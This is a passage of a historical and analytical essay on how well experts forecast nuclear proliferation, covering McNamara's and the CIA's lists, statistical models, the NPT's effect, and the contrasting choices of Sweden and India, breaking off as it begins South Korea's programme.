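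McNamara gave no probabilities, so we have to supply them. If a reader took the list to mean that all eight states would certainly arm by 1973, two of the squared errors are 0 and six are 1, so the score is 6/8, or 0.75, which is terrible. A reader could instead convert McNamara's ratings of motivation into probabilities: 90 per cent for "high", 60 for "moderate to high", 50 for "moderate" and 10 for "low or unclear". The squared errors are then 0.01 for China, 0.16 for Israel, 0.25 for West Germany and 0.01 for each of the other five. They add up to 0.47, so the score is about 0.06. The same probabilities add up to 2.5 expected new nuclear states, compared with the two that appeared.

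These percentages are invented, and it's easy to choose good ones once you know the outcome. But the result doesn't depend much on them. If "low or unclear" means 30 per cent, the score is still only 0.11 and the expected number is 3.5. McNamara's memorandum contained enough for a decent forecast, but people who repeated only the names and the total left most of it out.

A cruder method would also have beaten Kennedy's figure. Four states had acquired the bomb in the eighteen years to 1963, or one every four and a half years. At that rate there would have been about eight by the end of 1979, and there were seven or eight, depending on how one counts South Africa. (The method fails over a longer period. It would give eighteen nuclear states in 2026, twice the real number, because acquisitions became rarer.)

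### After the Chinese and Indian tests

China's nuclear test in October 1964 alarmed Washington, and President Johnson appointed a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. It reported in January 1965 that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". The committee thought that if India or Japan decided to build a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and that it would then be unrealistic to expect West Germany and other European countries to hold back. It warned that proliferation might begin to accelerate "within a matter of months".

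The intelligence analysts were less alarmed. In 1966 they dropped the industrial countries from the top of their list and named only India as likely to be in a position to go nuclear over the next several years. They thought Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt were further off and would need foreign help. Beaton, who had been optimistic in 1962, was now much more pessimistic. He suggested that eight more states could acquire nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1985, and that 32 states in total could have them by 1995, when the actual number was eight.

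India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 persuaded the analysts to adopt the more pessimistic view. In 1975 the CIA named ten more countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives. The agency could suggest only trying to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts".

| Forecast | States named | By | Armed by then | Armed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate, 1957 (top group) | Canada, France, Sweden | 1967 | France | None |
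| McNamara, February 1963 | China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany, Israel | 1973 | China, Israel | India, South Africa |
| Intelligence estimate, June 1963 (states able to build) | China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy, West Germany | 1973 | China, Israel | India |
| Beaton, 1966 (first group) | Canada, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Italy, Egypt, Pakistan, South Africa | 1985 | South Africa | Pakistan |
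| CIA, 1975 | Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt, Spain | No date | Not applicable | Pakistan, South Africa |

Only two of the ten states on the CIA's list built nuclear weapons, but the list looks more accurate as a guide to which states would try. Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil, Libya and Iran all did nuclear work that alarmed their neighbours or Washington. However, the list left out North Korea, which built nuclear weapons, and Iraq, which tried to.

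Japan appears in most of these forecasts. Some commentators of the 1970s thought it was certain to acquire nuclear weapons unless the United States renewed its guarantee, but by the early 1980s expert opinion had shifted to expecting that it would not. The end of the Cold War revived the older view. John Mearsheimer, in *Back to the Future* (1990), argued that a Germany without American protection would have good reason to want its own nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz, in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), expected both Germany and Japan to face strong pressure to become great powers again and to acquire nuclear arsenals.

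Neither has done so. Mearsheimer's forecast is easier to defend because it was conditional on both superpowers leaving Europe, and American forces stayed. Waltz set no date for his forecast, nor for his later one about Japan.

### Why the forecasts ran high

Every state that acquired the bomb had already appeared on at least one forecaster's list. Yusuf credits the forecasters for this, but it is a modest success because he pools sixty years of lists. He calculates that if every state that was ever a leading suspect had acquired the bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers when he wrote. He considers Sweden, Japan and West Germany the clearest mistakes. The forecasters were also bad at predicting dates, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. Almost nobody foresaw that India would test again in 1998.

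Yusuf also criticises their methods. Apart from the National Planning Association's studies, he found no work that explained the basis for its projections. Experts reacted strongly to single events: the Chinese test, the Indian test, and the 2003 exposure of the black market run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. Between 1966 and 1975, the official list of states likely to acquire nuclear weapons next grew from one country to ten, and the main event in between was the Indian test.

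Some of the excess in these forecasts may have been reasonable. For a government, failing to spot a new nuclear state is much more harmful than watching a state that never arms. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, an intelligence agency should watch any state with more than a one in eleven chance of arming. Most states on such a list will never build a bomb, but that does not make them failed predictions. It is a mistake to count the states worth watching and report the total as a forecast, which is roughly what happened with McNamara's eight.

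Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts of all persuasions shared a picture of history in which the number of nuclear states can only rise. He traces this picture to the word "proliferation", which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter borrowed from biology in 1961. Cells proliferate by dividing automatically, and in a cancer they do so until they kill the patient. Applied to weapons, the metaphor suggests that the bomb spreads by itself, that any state able to build one will do so, that each case sets off others, and that only outsiders can stop it. Experts who accept this view can argue about how fast the weapons will spread, but they are unlikely to ask whether states want them.

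Pelopidas counts at most 39 states that have ever engaged in nuclear activities that might have led to a weapon. Ten acquired one and 28 gave up. Between 1991 and 1996 the number of states with nuclear weapons on their soil fell from ten to six, or from eleven to seven counting India. He thinks experts remember the times they were surprised to learn that a state had a bomb, but forget the times they were surprised to learn that it did not. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, intelligence officials remained suspicious long after the inspections had ended. When the Americans found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, experts first wondered whether Iraq had moved them to Syria.

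Pelopidas is persuasive about what experts remember, but the "proliferation" metaphor can't have started these forecasts, because Healey, the National Planning Association and the analysts of 1957 were all making them before Wohlstetter used the word. Pelopidas concedes that changing the vocabulary would not solve the problem. The CIA analysts of June 1963, who put "proliferation" in their title, still gave proper weight to what each country wanted.

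### Chain reactions

Forecasts that many states would acquire nuclear weapons nearly always relied on a chain reaction. In 1977 the American scholars Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described five possible chains. One ran from India through Pakistan, Iran and the Arab states to Israel, and perhaps on to Brazil and Argentina. Another linked Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and a third ran from Japan through Indonesia and Australia to West Germany, Italy and Spain. The idea outlasted the Cold War, and in 2003 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told the Senate that the "domino theory" of the new century "may well be nuclear".

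The American bomb led to the Soviet one and helped bring about China's, China's was a factor in India's, and India's led to Pakistan's. But this chain has grown one state at a time, with years or decades between the links. Of the states in the chains forecast in 1977, only Pakistan has since acquired nuclear weapons. India and Israel had already done so. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and twenty years later South Korea and Japan still have none.

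A chain of acquisitions, like a nuclear chain reaction, dies out if each one prompts fewer than one other on average. Ten states have built nuclear weapons. On a generous count, five did so largely in answer to a rival's bomb: the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, whose rival was the United States. Each acquisition has therefore prompted about half of another on average. At that rate, one acquisition leads, directly and indirectly, to one more in the long run (a half plus a quarter plus an eighth, and so on). The count is rough, and North Korea's neighbours could still add to it, but the rate is far lower than in the branching chains that forecasters predicted.

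In 1963 the CIA's analysts wrote that once Israel had nuclear weapons, Egypt would "almost certainly" strive to offset them. According to Pelopidas, Egypt began its nuclear programme in the 1950s, when it had stronger conventional forces than Israel and knew little about Israel's nuclear work. It gave up its nuclear ambitions in the early 1970s, even though by then it had lost the 1967 war, knew much more about the Israeli bomb, and had no dependable Soviet guarantee.

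Inability may explain some of this. The American analysts thought Egypt could not build a bomb on its own for at least ten years. Pelopidas cites a later study which found that Egypt's resources in the 1960s matched or exceeded those of Israel and Pakistan when they began their programs. Egypt is a strong case against the chain reaction if that study is right, but if the analysts were right, it shows only that a state cannot respond to a rival's bomb by building its own unless it is able to.

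### Statistical models

Political scientists later tried to replace lists with statistics. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), followed about 150 countries from 1945 to 2000 and coded when each explored, pursued and acquired nuclear weapons. Their methods included hazard models, which estimate how a state's circumstances change its chance of taking the next step in a given year if it hasn't already. States in frequent disputes or lasting rivalries were more likely to move towards the bomb. States that had a great-power ally or were more open to trade were less likely to. Economic growth raised the risk in poor countries, but the effect levelled off and then reversed as countries became rich.

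In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke distinguished states' opportunity to build nuclear weapons from their willingness to do so. They measured opportunity with a seven-part index that included uranium deposits, trained specialists and electricity supply. Security threats and technical capacity helped explain which states started a programme, while threats, economic strength and domestic politics helped explain which states acquired a weapon. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide. It is hard to know how much the treaty restrained its members, because states that did not want the bomb had less reason to stay out.

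These studies give some support to most of the proposed explanations: threats, alliances, open markets and technical ability. They are much less useful for predicting which state will be next. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan attribute this partly to the small number of cases and to disagreement among scholars about how to code them.

The small number of cases limits what statistical models can predict. Observing 150 countries for fifty years gives 7,500 country-years, with only about ten acquisitions among them. A model that caught nine of the ten and raised a false alarm in only 5 per cent of the other country-years would be excellent by the usual standards, but it would produce about 375 false alarms, or roughly forty for every correct warning. A model that never predicted an acquisition would be wrong in only about one country-year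 in a thousand, but it would be useless. With so few acquisitions, changing the date for one country or dropping it from the data can also change the results.

Scholars disagree about which states to count, and some lists are much shorter than Pelopidas's 39. He reaches that total by adding Syria to a study that lists 38 states, four of them doubtful. Another study he draws on lists 36. His total includes Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which he is reluctant to count because they inherited Soviet weapons and never set out to build any. These choices affect the base rate, meaning the share of states that acquire the bomb. It is about one in four among Pelopidas's 39 and one in twenty among members of the United Nations. The first figure is the better starting point for a state that has already begun. Healey's rule implied that every state able to acquire the bomb would do so.

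### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

A good defense of the forecasts is that a warning can fail to come true because people act on it. The governments that read these forecasts went on to build a treaty, an inspection system and a set of export controls, and the forecasts may have been right about what would have happened without them.

The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation forecast that many states would arm unless the United States acted, but it said a major effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding the spread". It asked for a worldwide non-proliferation treaty, a complete test ban, nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa, stronger international inspections, and economic penalties severe enough to reverse a decision to build nuclear weapons. Several of these followed within a few years. Yusuf thinks the Kennedy and Johnson administrations' interest in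 arms control may well have come partly from the intelligence warnings, though he also finds periods in which policy ignored the warnings.

*A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (Rostow, 1964), a paper in the committee's files, shows how such a policy could work. Rostow listed the reasons each government might see for and against acquiring the bomb, and urged Washington to weaken the reasons for it and strengthen those against it, country by country. He thought pride and fear of China pushed India toward the bomb, while cost and worry about Pakistan held it back. He suggested finding India other sources of prestige, such as a seat on the United Nations Security Council. He thought Washington should tactfully tell Japan that a small arsenal would make it more vulnerable and might weaken the American commitment to defend it. He saw Israel's reasons as almost wholly military and its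 tie to the United States as the only major restraint. Sweden's decision, he thought, would probably depend on whether the policy worked everywhere else.

If the warnings stopped the spread, most of the states that abstained should have wanted the bomb until someone dissuaded them. That is doubtful for many states on the lists. The analysts of 1960 saw no interest in acquiring the bomb in Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia or Belgium. Yusuf attributes this to trust in American protection through NATO, which cannot explain the lack of interest in Switzerland or Australia. American protection of the other five countries was also a policy, but it dated from 1949 and the forecasts did not cause it.

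Of the four states Rostow identified as targets for Washington's new policies, Japan and Sweden did not acquire nuclear weapons, but Israel and India did. These two failures are not clean tests of the policies, because India never got a formal guarantee and American presidents put other interests ahead of stopping Israel. They do show that warnings about proliferation did not reliably lead to the policies they called for.

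The reply is more plausible for West Germany, Japan and Sweden, and later for South Korea and Taiwan. But even if all five would have acquired nuclear weapons had American policy not stopped them, there would be fourteen nuclear states today, which is below the bottom of Kennedy's range for the 1970s and less than half of Beaton's 32 for 1995. To reach those numbers, the five would have had to prompt many other states to acquire weapons too, and the record of such chain reactions gives little reason to expect that.

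The reply therefore explains some of the overestimate, but only for forecasts that allowed for a change of policy. It can't justify Healey's claim or any other forecast that states would arm whatever anyone did. If treaties, guarantees and threats kept even West Germany from building a bomb, a German bomb was not inevitable.

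## Sweden and India: two capable states that chose differently

The CIA's June 1963 estimate put Sweden about two years closer to a bomb than India. Sweden faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Neither country had a formal ally. Anyone forecasting from ability alone would have expected Sweden to get the bomb first. Sweden never built one, while India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998.

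### How close Sweden came

Within weeks of Hiroshima, Sweden's military leaders asked the new National Defence Research Agency (FOA) what the country could do with the technology. FOA's first report, in 1948, was optimistic (Jonter 2019, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*). Sweden had good scientists and plenty of uranium, though the ore was poor. A state-controlled company, AB Atomenergi, was already developing civilian nuclear power, and in 1949 it agreed to divide the work with FOA. FOA would study weapons, and the company would build reactors and a reprocessing plant that could supply plutonium for weapons. The government held its first meeting on nuclear weapons only in November 1955.

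Sweden wanted to be self-sufficient because American export controls made it hard to import uranium for weapons. It chose heavy-water reactors because they can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium suitable for bombs. In 1955 FOA concluded that it could make a weapon if it had the plutonium. Its scientists planned for 100 tactical (battlefield) weapons. The commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, wanted nuclear weapons mainly for use against an invasion.

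According to Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010), Sweden could by 1968 have produced nuclear weapons within a few years. His later article notes that it still lacked a reprocessing plant, a supply of heavy water, and aircraft adapted to carry the bombs. Sweden had planned a heavy-water factory but never built it. One of its heavy-water reactors ran for civilian purposes only, and another never went into service. Sweden could probably have closed these gaps in a few years, but no Swedish government ever decided to do so.

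### The decision Sweden kept postponing

Swedlund started the public debate in 1954 with a report calling for nuclear weapons. The Conservatives supported him, and the Liberals were open to the idea. The governing Social Democrats were split. Their women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the strongest opponent of the bomb. Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had studied some physics, at first favoured acquiring the bomb.

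In February 1956 Erlander asked his party's board to put off the decision. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technology, and that a Swedish bomb would disturb the disarmament talks between the superpowers. Delay also suited both factions, since opponents could keep campaigning while supporters continued the technical work. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out, but the board agreed to wait until 1958.

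That year the government drew up two research programmes, one to design a weapon and the other to protect Sweden against nuclear attack. In July the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, voted more money for protection research, but FOA went on studying weapon designs and their cost as part of that research. A party committee set up in December 1958 and chaired by Erlander later recommended waiting until at least the mid-1960s. It also ruled out research aimed directly at making weapons, though it had trouble saying where defensive research ended.

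Swedish opinion turned against the bomb while the politicians waited. In 1957, 40 per cent of the public supported a Swedish bomb and 36 per cent opposed it. By 1965, 17 per cent were in favour and 69 per cent against. Churches, trade unions and the temperance movement had joined the campaign against it, and between 1954 and 1959 Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject. Erlander changed his mind too. He began to have doubts in 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that the bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable.

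The armed forces lost interest for their own reasons. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the money for nuclear weapons, and feared for their own budgets. The air force might have had to cut back or give up an expensive new fighter it was developing to pay for the bomb. As the Kennedy administration moved away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of using nuclear weapons on a huge scale at the start of a war, Swedish planners began to rethink what such weapons were for. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the bomb a political matter and asked only for research money.

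This is a good case for Sagan's domestic politics model, except that the military had reason to oppose the bomb, which would have taken money from weapons the services wanted more.

### American pressure and an unspoken guarantee

The United States also influenced Sweden's decision. It feared that if a peaceful democracy built the bomb, many others would follow, and by 1960 it firmly opposed any Swedish weapon. It had some leverage because it had already let Sweden buy and build American missile systems. At the end of the 1950s it cut the price of enriched uranium. This made light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and enriched fuel, much cheaper to run than Sweden's heavy-water design. Weapons-grade material is harder to get from the spent fuel of light-water reactors, and buyers of American uranium had to promise not to use it for weapons. Sweden decided it could not justify the cost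 of heavy-water reactors for electricity alone, which weakened the link between its power programme and a bomb.

A 1960 US National Security Council document said that if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States should be prepared to help as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Jonter finds no evidence that Washington told the Swedish government this. Swedish commanders nevertheless seem to have concluded that the American nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden. Jonter thinks this made it easier for them, and for the Conservatives, to give up on a Swedish bomb.

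In his memorandum of November 1964, Rostow similarly guessed that Sweden expected the American commitment to its defence to stay much the same whether or not it built a bomb. If he was right, American protection reduced Sweden's need for nuclear weapons, but Sweden did not abstain for fear of losing that protection.

The security model can therefore explain Swedish restraint, but only by relying on a guarantee that nobody is known to have given. The Swedish commanders' belief in such a guarantee is evidence for the model, but it is weakened by the fact that Erlander had begun to doubt the case for a bomb by 1957, before the American document existed. Jonter finds it hard to imagine that Sweden would have reversed course without Erlander's management. That is plausible, though by 1965 a prime minister who wanted the bomb would have had to overcome opposition from most of the public and find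 the money without much help from the military.

### India's ten-year delay

According to the security explanation, India had to respond to the Chinese nuclear test, but its scientists needed time to develop an explosive and tested one as soon as they had it, in 1974. Sagan thinks this explanation is wrong about the years between the two tests. India had an advanced civilian programme and could have had a weapon by the mid-to-late 1960s, but there is no sign of the crash effort that the security model predicts. India also did not consistently seek a guarantee from a nuclear power. Its officials thought bilateral guarantees were incompatible with non-alignment, refused to consider foreign bases, and publicly doubted that any promise would be credible.

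Indian officials argued for years over whether to build a bomb. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that India could build one in eighteen months and an arsenal of fifty for less than $21 million. His figure left out the reactors, the plants for separating plutonium, and the cost of taking scientists off other work. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed a bomb, partly because he thought it would cost too much. But he compromised by approving a secret project to bring India within six months of a "peaceful nuclear explosion", supposedly for civil engineering. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed all nuclear explosives and stopped the project.

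Sarabhai died in 1971. The scientists who favoured an explosion then lobbied the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, and allied with the defence laboratories, whose help they needed to make the explosive lenses that compress the plutonium. Gandhi approved a test early in 1974. India carried it out on 18 May and called it peaceful.

Sagan admits that nobody knows why Indira Gandhi agreed to the 1974 test. At the decisive meetings she asked no questions and gave no reasons. But the way the government decided does not suggest that defence was its main concern. The defence minister reportedly learned of the test ten days beforehand, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Nobody asked the armed forces how a bomb would affect their war plans. Afterwards India had no systematic programme of further tests, and it was unprepared when Canada immediately ended its nuclear assistance.

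Gandhi stood to gain at home. India was in recession, riots had broken out in several regions, and her government's popularity was at its lowest ever. The test took place during her crackdown on a railway strike. In a poll that June, 91 per cent of literate adults had heard of the explosion, and 90 per cent of those were proud of it. Her support rose by a third within a month. The pollsters attributed part of the rise to her handling of the strike, though Sagan thinks the test mattered more. She later denied that domestic concerns had influenced her, but conceded that the test "would have been useful for elections".

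Most governments would welcome a rise in the polls, so having that motive does not prove that Gandhi acted on it. Sagan's better argument is about timing. India waited ten years after China's 1964 test, then tested its own device less than three years after defeating Pakistan and helping to split it in two. It had also signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971, and was arguably safer in 1974 than in 1964. A defender of the security explanation could reply that the United States had sided with Pakistan in the 1971 war, sent an aircraft carrier towards India, and was becoming friendly with China. This might explain why Gandhi was receptive to a test, but not why her government left the defence ministry out of the decision.

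Security may explain more of the waiting than Sagan allows. Rostow thought that Indian leaders might expect more support from Washington and Moscow without a bomb than with one. They might also fear that China would attack an Indian programme before India had a usable arsenal. Both concerns would lead a government to hold back, and neither comes from scientists or voters. But if a Chinese bomb can be a reason for India either to build its own or to hold back, the security model can't predict anything until it specifies which.

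### Twenty-four years between the explosion and the weapons

After 1974 India accumulated nuclear material and components but did not test again for twenty-four years. By the mid-1990s, outside estimates of how many weapons it could deploy at short notice ranged from 25 to 105. On the security reading, this policy cleverly deterred China without provoking India's neighbours to arm. Sagan thinks this rationale looks more like a later justification for a capability that India had developed for other reasons.

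Neither reading explains this period well. If India held back to keep its neighbours from arming, the policy failed with Pakistan, yet India kept to it. If prime ministers test bombs to win popularity, it is odd that none of Gandhi's successors tested one for more than two decades, even though several led weak governments and the first test had been very popular. They may have held back because India had lost Canadian help after that test. Sagan wrote before India tested again in 1998, so he could not explain why it did.

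Atal Behari Vajpayee, of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, took office in March 1998, and India tested nuclear weapons that May. China had been a nuclear power for thirty-three years, so the Chinese bomb alone cannot explain the timing. The domestic model explains it better if we look at which party was in power rather than how popular it was. Vajpayee's party had promised in its manifesto to exercise the nuclear option. But some of the pressure to test existed before he took office. An earlier government, led by the Congress party's P. V. Narasimha Rao, had prepared a test in 1995 and called it off after American satellites detected the work.

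### Pakistan's response

Pakistan is the clearest case of a state building the bomb in reaction to a rival. India had more soldiers and better weapons, had just defeated Pakistan, and in 1974 showed that it could make a nuclear explosion. On the realist account that Sagan summarises, it was then "inevitable" that Pakistan would seek a weapon as quickly as possible. Pakistan did so, partly with enrichment technology that A. Q. Khan had brought from Europe and later sold to others. India tested weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own later that month.

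Even Pakistan's programme began before the Indian explosion. The Pakistani leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered his scientists and asked them for a bomb in January 1972, a month after a conventional military defeat cost Pakistan its eastern half, now Bangladesh. The Indian test in 1974 made the work more urgent, and from then on the programme continued through changes of government. Pakistan's response fits the security model much better than India's response to China does, because it followed the threat closely and persisted under different leaders.

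### Leaders who feel fear and pride

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), the political scientist Jacques Hymans attributes choices like India's to the leader in power. He argues that nobody can reliably weigh the benefits of acquiring the bomb against the harms, so leaders fall back on their idea of what their nation is. In the chapter *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, he classifies that idea by how the leader sees the nation in relation to a particular rival. Leaders are "oppositional" if they see the two nations as simply opposed, and "sportsmanlike" if they see them as rivals who also belong to some larger community. They are "nationalist" if they think their nation is naturally the rival's equal, and "subaltern" if they think it is naturally inferior.

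| Leader's view of the nation | Emotion towards the rival | Likely to seek the bomb? | Likely to seek a superpower's nuclear guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Fear and pride | Yes | Perhaps |
| Oppositional subaltern | Fear | No | Yes |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Pride | No | No |
| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Neither | No | Probably not |

Fear makes a leader exaggerate the threat and want to act quickly. Pride makes the leader confident that the nation can build and control the weapon, and unwilling to depend on anyone else. A leader who feels only fear looks for a protector, and one who feels only pride sees no need for a bomb. Hymans thinks the arrival of an oppositional nationalist is "practically a sufficient condition" for a decision to build, provided that the country has some nuclear experience, it is dealing intensely with the rival, and the leader has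 reasonable control of the state.

Hymans's Indian example is Vajpayee, who, in an article from Smith College, where Hymans then taught, tells his subordinates that "there was no need for much thought. We just have to do it." Hymans's theory predicts such haste. But Vajpayee's party had promised in its manifesto to exercise the nuclear option, so it had presumably given the decision some thought before taking office.

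Hymans tested the theory on France, Australia, Argentina and India. He classified all four as having the technical capacity, a stronger regional rival and, at the relevant time, a well-placed nuclear bureaucracy, but only France and India built the bomb. He measured leaders' views by content analysis, coding passages of text by fixed rules and counting them. He first planned to measure a whole nation's identity from school history books, but his research convinced him that leaders of the same country can see it quite differently, so he turned to their speeches.

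In *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation* (2021), Hymans recalls that his original hypothesis involved only fear and hostility. In Australia he found that every prime minister from Robert Menzies to William McMahon feared Asian communism, but only John Gorton pushed hard for a bomb. On the flight to India he added pride as a second dimension, and Gorton then stood out as the only oppositional nationalist. Adding pride may have improved the theory, but Australia can't count as a test of an idea he devised to fit it. Argentina is a better test because he went there later. He expected to find that the military government had sought the bomb, but secret documents persuaded him that it had not.

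He also writes that the coding rules in his original dissertation, which he simplified for the book, were "baroquely elaborate" and that the data could be interpreted in different ways. Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008) reviewed the book together with Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* in *Divining Nuclear Intentions*. They thought the two books represented the best of contemporary social science but tended "to overinterpret evidence".

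How well India fits the theory depends largely on which date counts as the decision. Hymans uses 1998 but says in a table note that this is open to question. If the decision was Gandhi's approval of the 1974 explosion, she would have to have been an oppositional nationalist for the theory to hold. But Hymans says that a different view of India, that of its first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, remained dominant among its leaders into the 1990s. Rao's preparations in 1995 raise the same difficulty.

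Sweden was not one of Hymans's cases, and it fits his theory only partly. Erlander spent years reading and consulting physicists before he made up his mind, whereas Hymans expects leaders who want the bomb to decide quickly. But Hymans also assumes that leaders take office with a stable view of the nation. Erlander first favoured the bomb and later opposed it, while leading the same country and facing the same rival. His idea of Sweden may have changed, but his account of reading, discussing and thinking suggests that arguments about the weapon changed his mind.

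### Norms before and after the treaty

In the 1950s a European government could present the bomb as the next step in modern defence, but by 1968 Sweden would have had to justify defying a treaty that most states were about to accept. Jonter's 2010 article lists stronger international norms against proliferation as one of several reasons why Sweden stopped pursuing the bomb, along with public opposition, American pressure and the needs of the civilian power programme.

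Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), which includes Sweden among its cases, distinguishes two ways that norms influence governments. Some governments come to believe they are better off without the bomb, while others still see its attractions but conform to avoid social penalties. Erlander seems to belong in the first group by 1961. Sweden's diplomacy gave later governments a reason to conform as well. The country proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests at the United Nations in January 1957, and in 1962 it joined the new disarmament committee in Geneva, where Alva Myrdal led the Swedish work. Building a bomb would have discredited a policy that was bringing Sweden influence and respect.

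The Non-Proliferation Treaty is limited as an explanation for Sweden's choice, because Swedish support for the bomb collapsed between 1957 and 1965 and the treaty opened for signature only in 1968. Swedish campaigners and diplomats were helping to create the nonproliferation norm that later bound their country, so it is hard to treat that norm as an outside cause.

The same norm did not have the same effect in India. Six years after the treaty opened for signature, a nuclear explosion made most literate Indians proud and helped their prime minister, Indira Gandhi. India had not signed, and many Indians objected to the treaty's unequal terms. Still, Gandhi's government called the explosion peaceful, which suggests some concern for foreign opinion, since a government seeking only prestige might have been happy to call it a bomb. Calling it peaceful may also have been an attempt to keep Canadian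 help.

### What joining the treaty changed

Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stopped its work on nuclear weapons, while India stayed out of the treaty and built them. But Sweden signed on 19 August 1968, seven years after Prime Minister Tage Erlander told Foreign Minister Östen Undén that the bomb would make the country less safe.

States that do not want the bomb are more likely to join the treaty in the first place. Researchers call this self-selection, and it can create a large difference between members and non-members even if the treaty has no effect on which states want the bomb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 states want the bomb, and that 4 of those 20 join the treaty, along with 76 of the other 80. Then 5 per cent of the 80 members want the bomb, compared with 80 per cent of the 20 non-members, a sixteenfold difference.

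Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then used this and other characteristics to match members with similar non-members. In the example above, this would mean comparing the 4 members that wanted the bomb with some of the 16 non-members that also did. They estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, almost six times the 1.14 per cent chance for a country inside it.

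This is stronger evidence than the thirteen earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed. Six of those linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The new result still isn't proof, because matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide its intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result, so the treaty probably restrained some states. It is less certain how many states it restrained, and by how much.

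A treaty may also matter after a government has made its choice. To build a bomb, Erlander's successors would have had to renounce a public commitment or cheat on it. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

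### Comparing the two choices

Sweden disproves the claim that an able state with a nuclear-armed neighbour and no formal ally will always build the bomb. The two cases also count against using technical ability to predict which states will build it, since American analysts thought Sweden was closer to a bomb than India, and Sweden stopped. Jonter concludes that an open, democratic country gives opponents of the bomb time to organise, as they did in Sweden. But India was also a democracy, and a few people there made the decision in secret, with the public applauding afterwards.

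It is much harder to say which difference between the two countries was decisive. Swedish commanders believed in American protection, while Indian officials doubted that any guarantee would hold. Sweden came to rely on American reactor technology, while India's scientists were willing to risk losing foreign help. Sweden had last fought Russia in 1809, whereas India had fought China two years before China's first nuclear test. Swedish governments gained prestige from disarmament, and Gandhi gained it from a nuclear test. Each of these differences points towards restraint in Sweden and a bomb in India, so comparing only these two countries cannot separate their effects or show how often capable states abstain.

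Sweden's choice may not be permanent either. Cole, in *Atomic Bombast*, treats it as a moratorium and asks what circumstances might compel Sweden to reconsider. He thinks this matters as much as how quickly Sweden could build a bomb. Sweden now has more reason for restraint, because joining NATO in 2024 gave it in writing the American commitment that its commanders had assumed in the 1960s.

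## South Korea and Taiwan: allies protected and restrained by the United States

South Korea and Taiwan had written American promises of protection, in defence treaties signed in 1953 and 1954, whereas Sweden's commanders counted on American protection without any such promise. Both allies worked towards nuclear weapons anyway, and both stopped under American pressure, Taiwan more than once. A security guarantee might restrain an ally by making nuclear weapons unnecessary, or by allowing the protector to threaten to withdraw its protection. Because the United States both protected and pressured these allies, the two effects are hard to separate.

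### South Korea's French plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration told Seoul that it would withdraw a division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American soldiers in South Korea. APLN's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (2020), a paper from a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, treats this notice as the trigger for the South Korean weapons programme. Burr's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (2017) adds that President Park Chung-hee already thought Washington had been too cautious in its crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969. Park launched a secret weapons effort, Project 890, in the early 1970s. The national archives hold few documents on it, according to the Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History*, so historians rely on interviews and press reports for what happened inside the programme.

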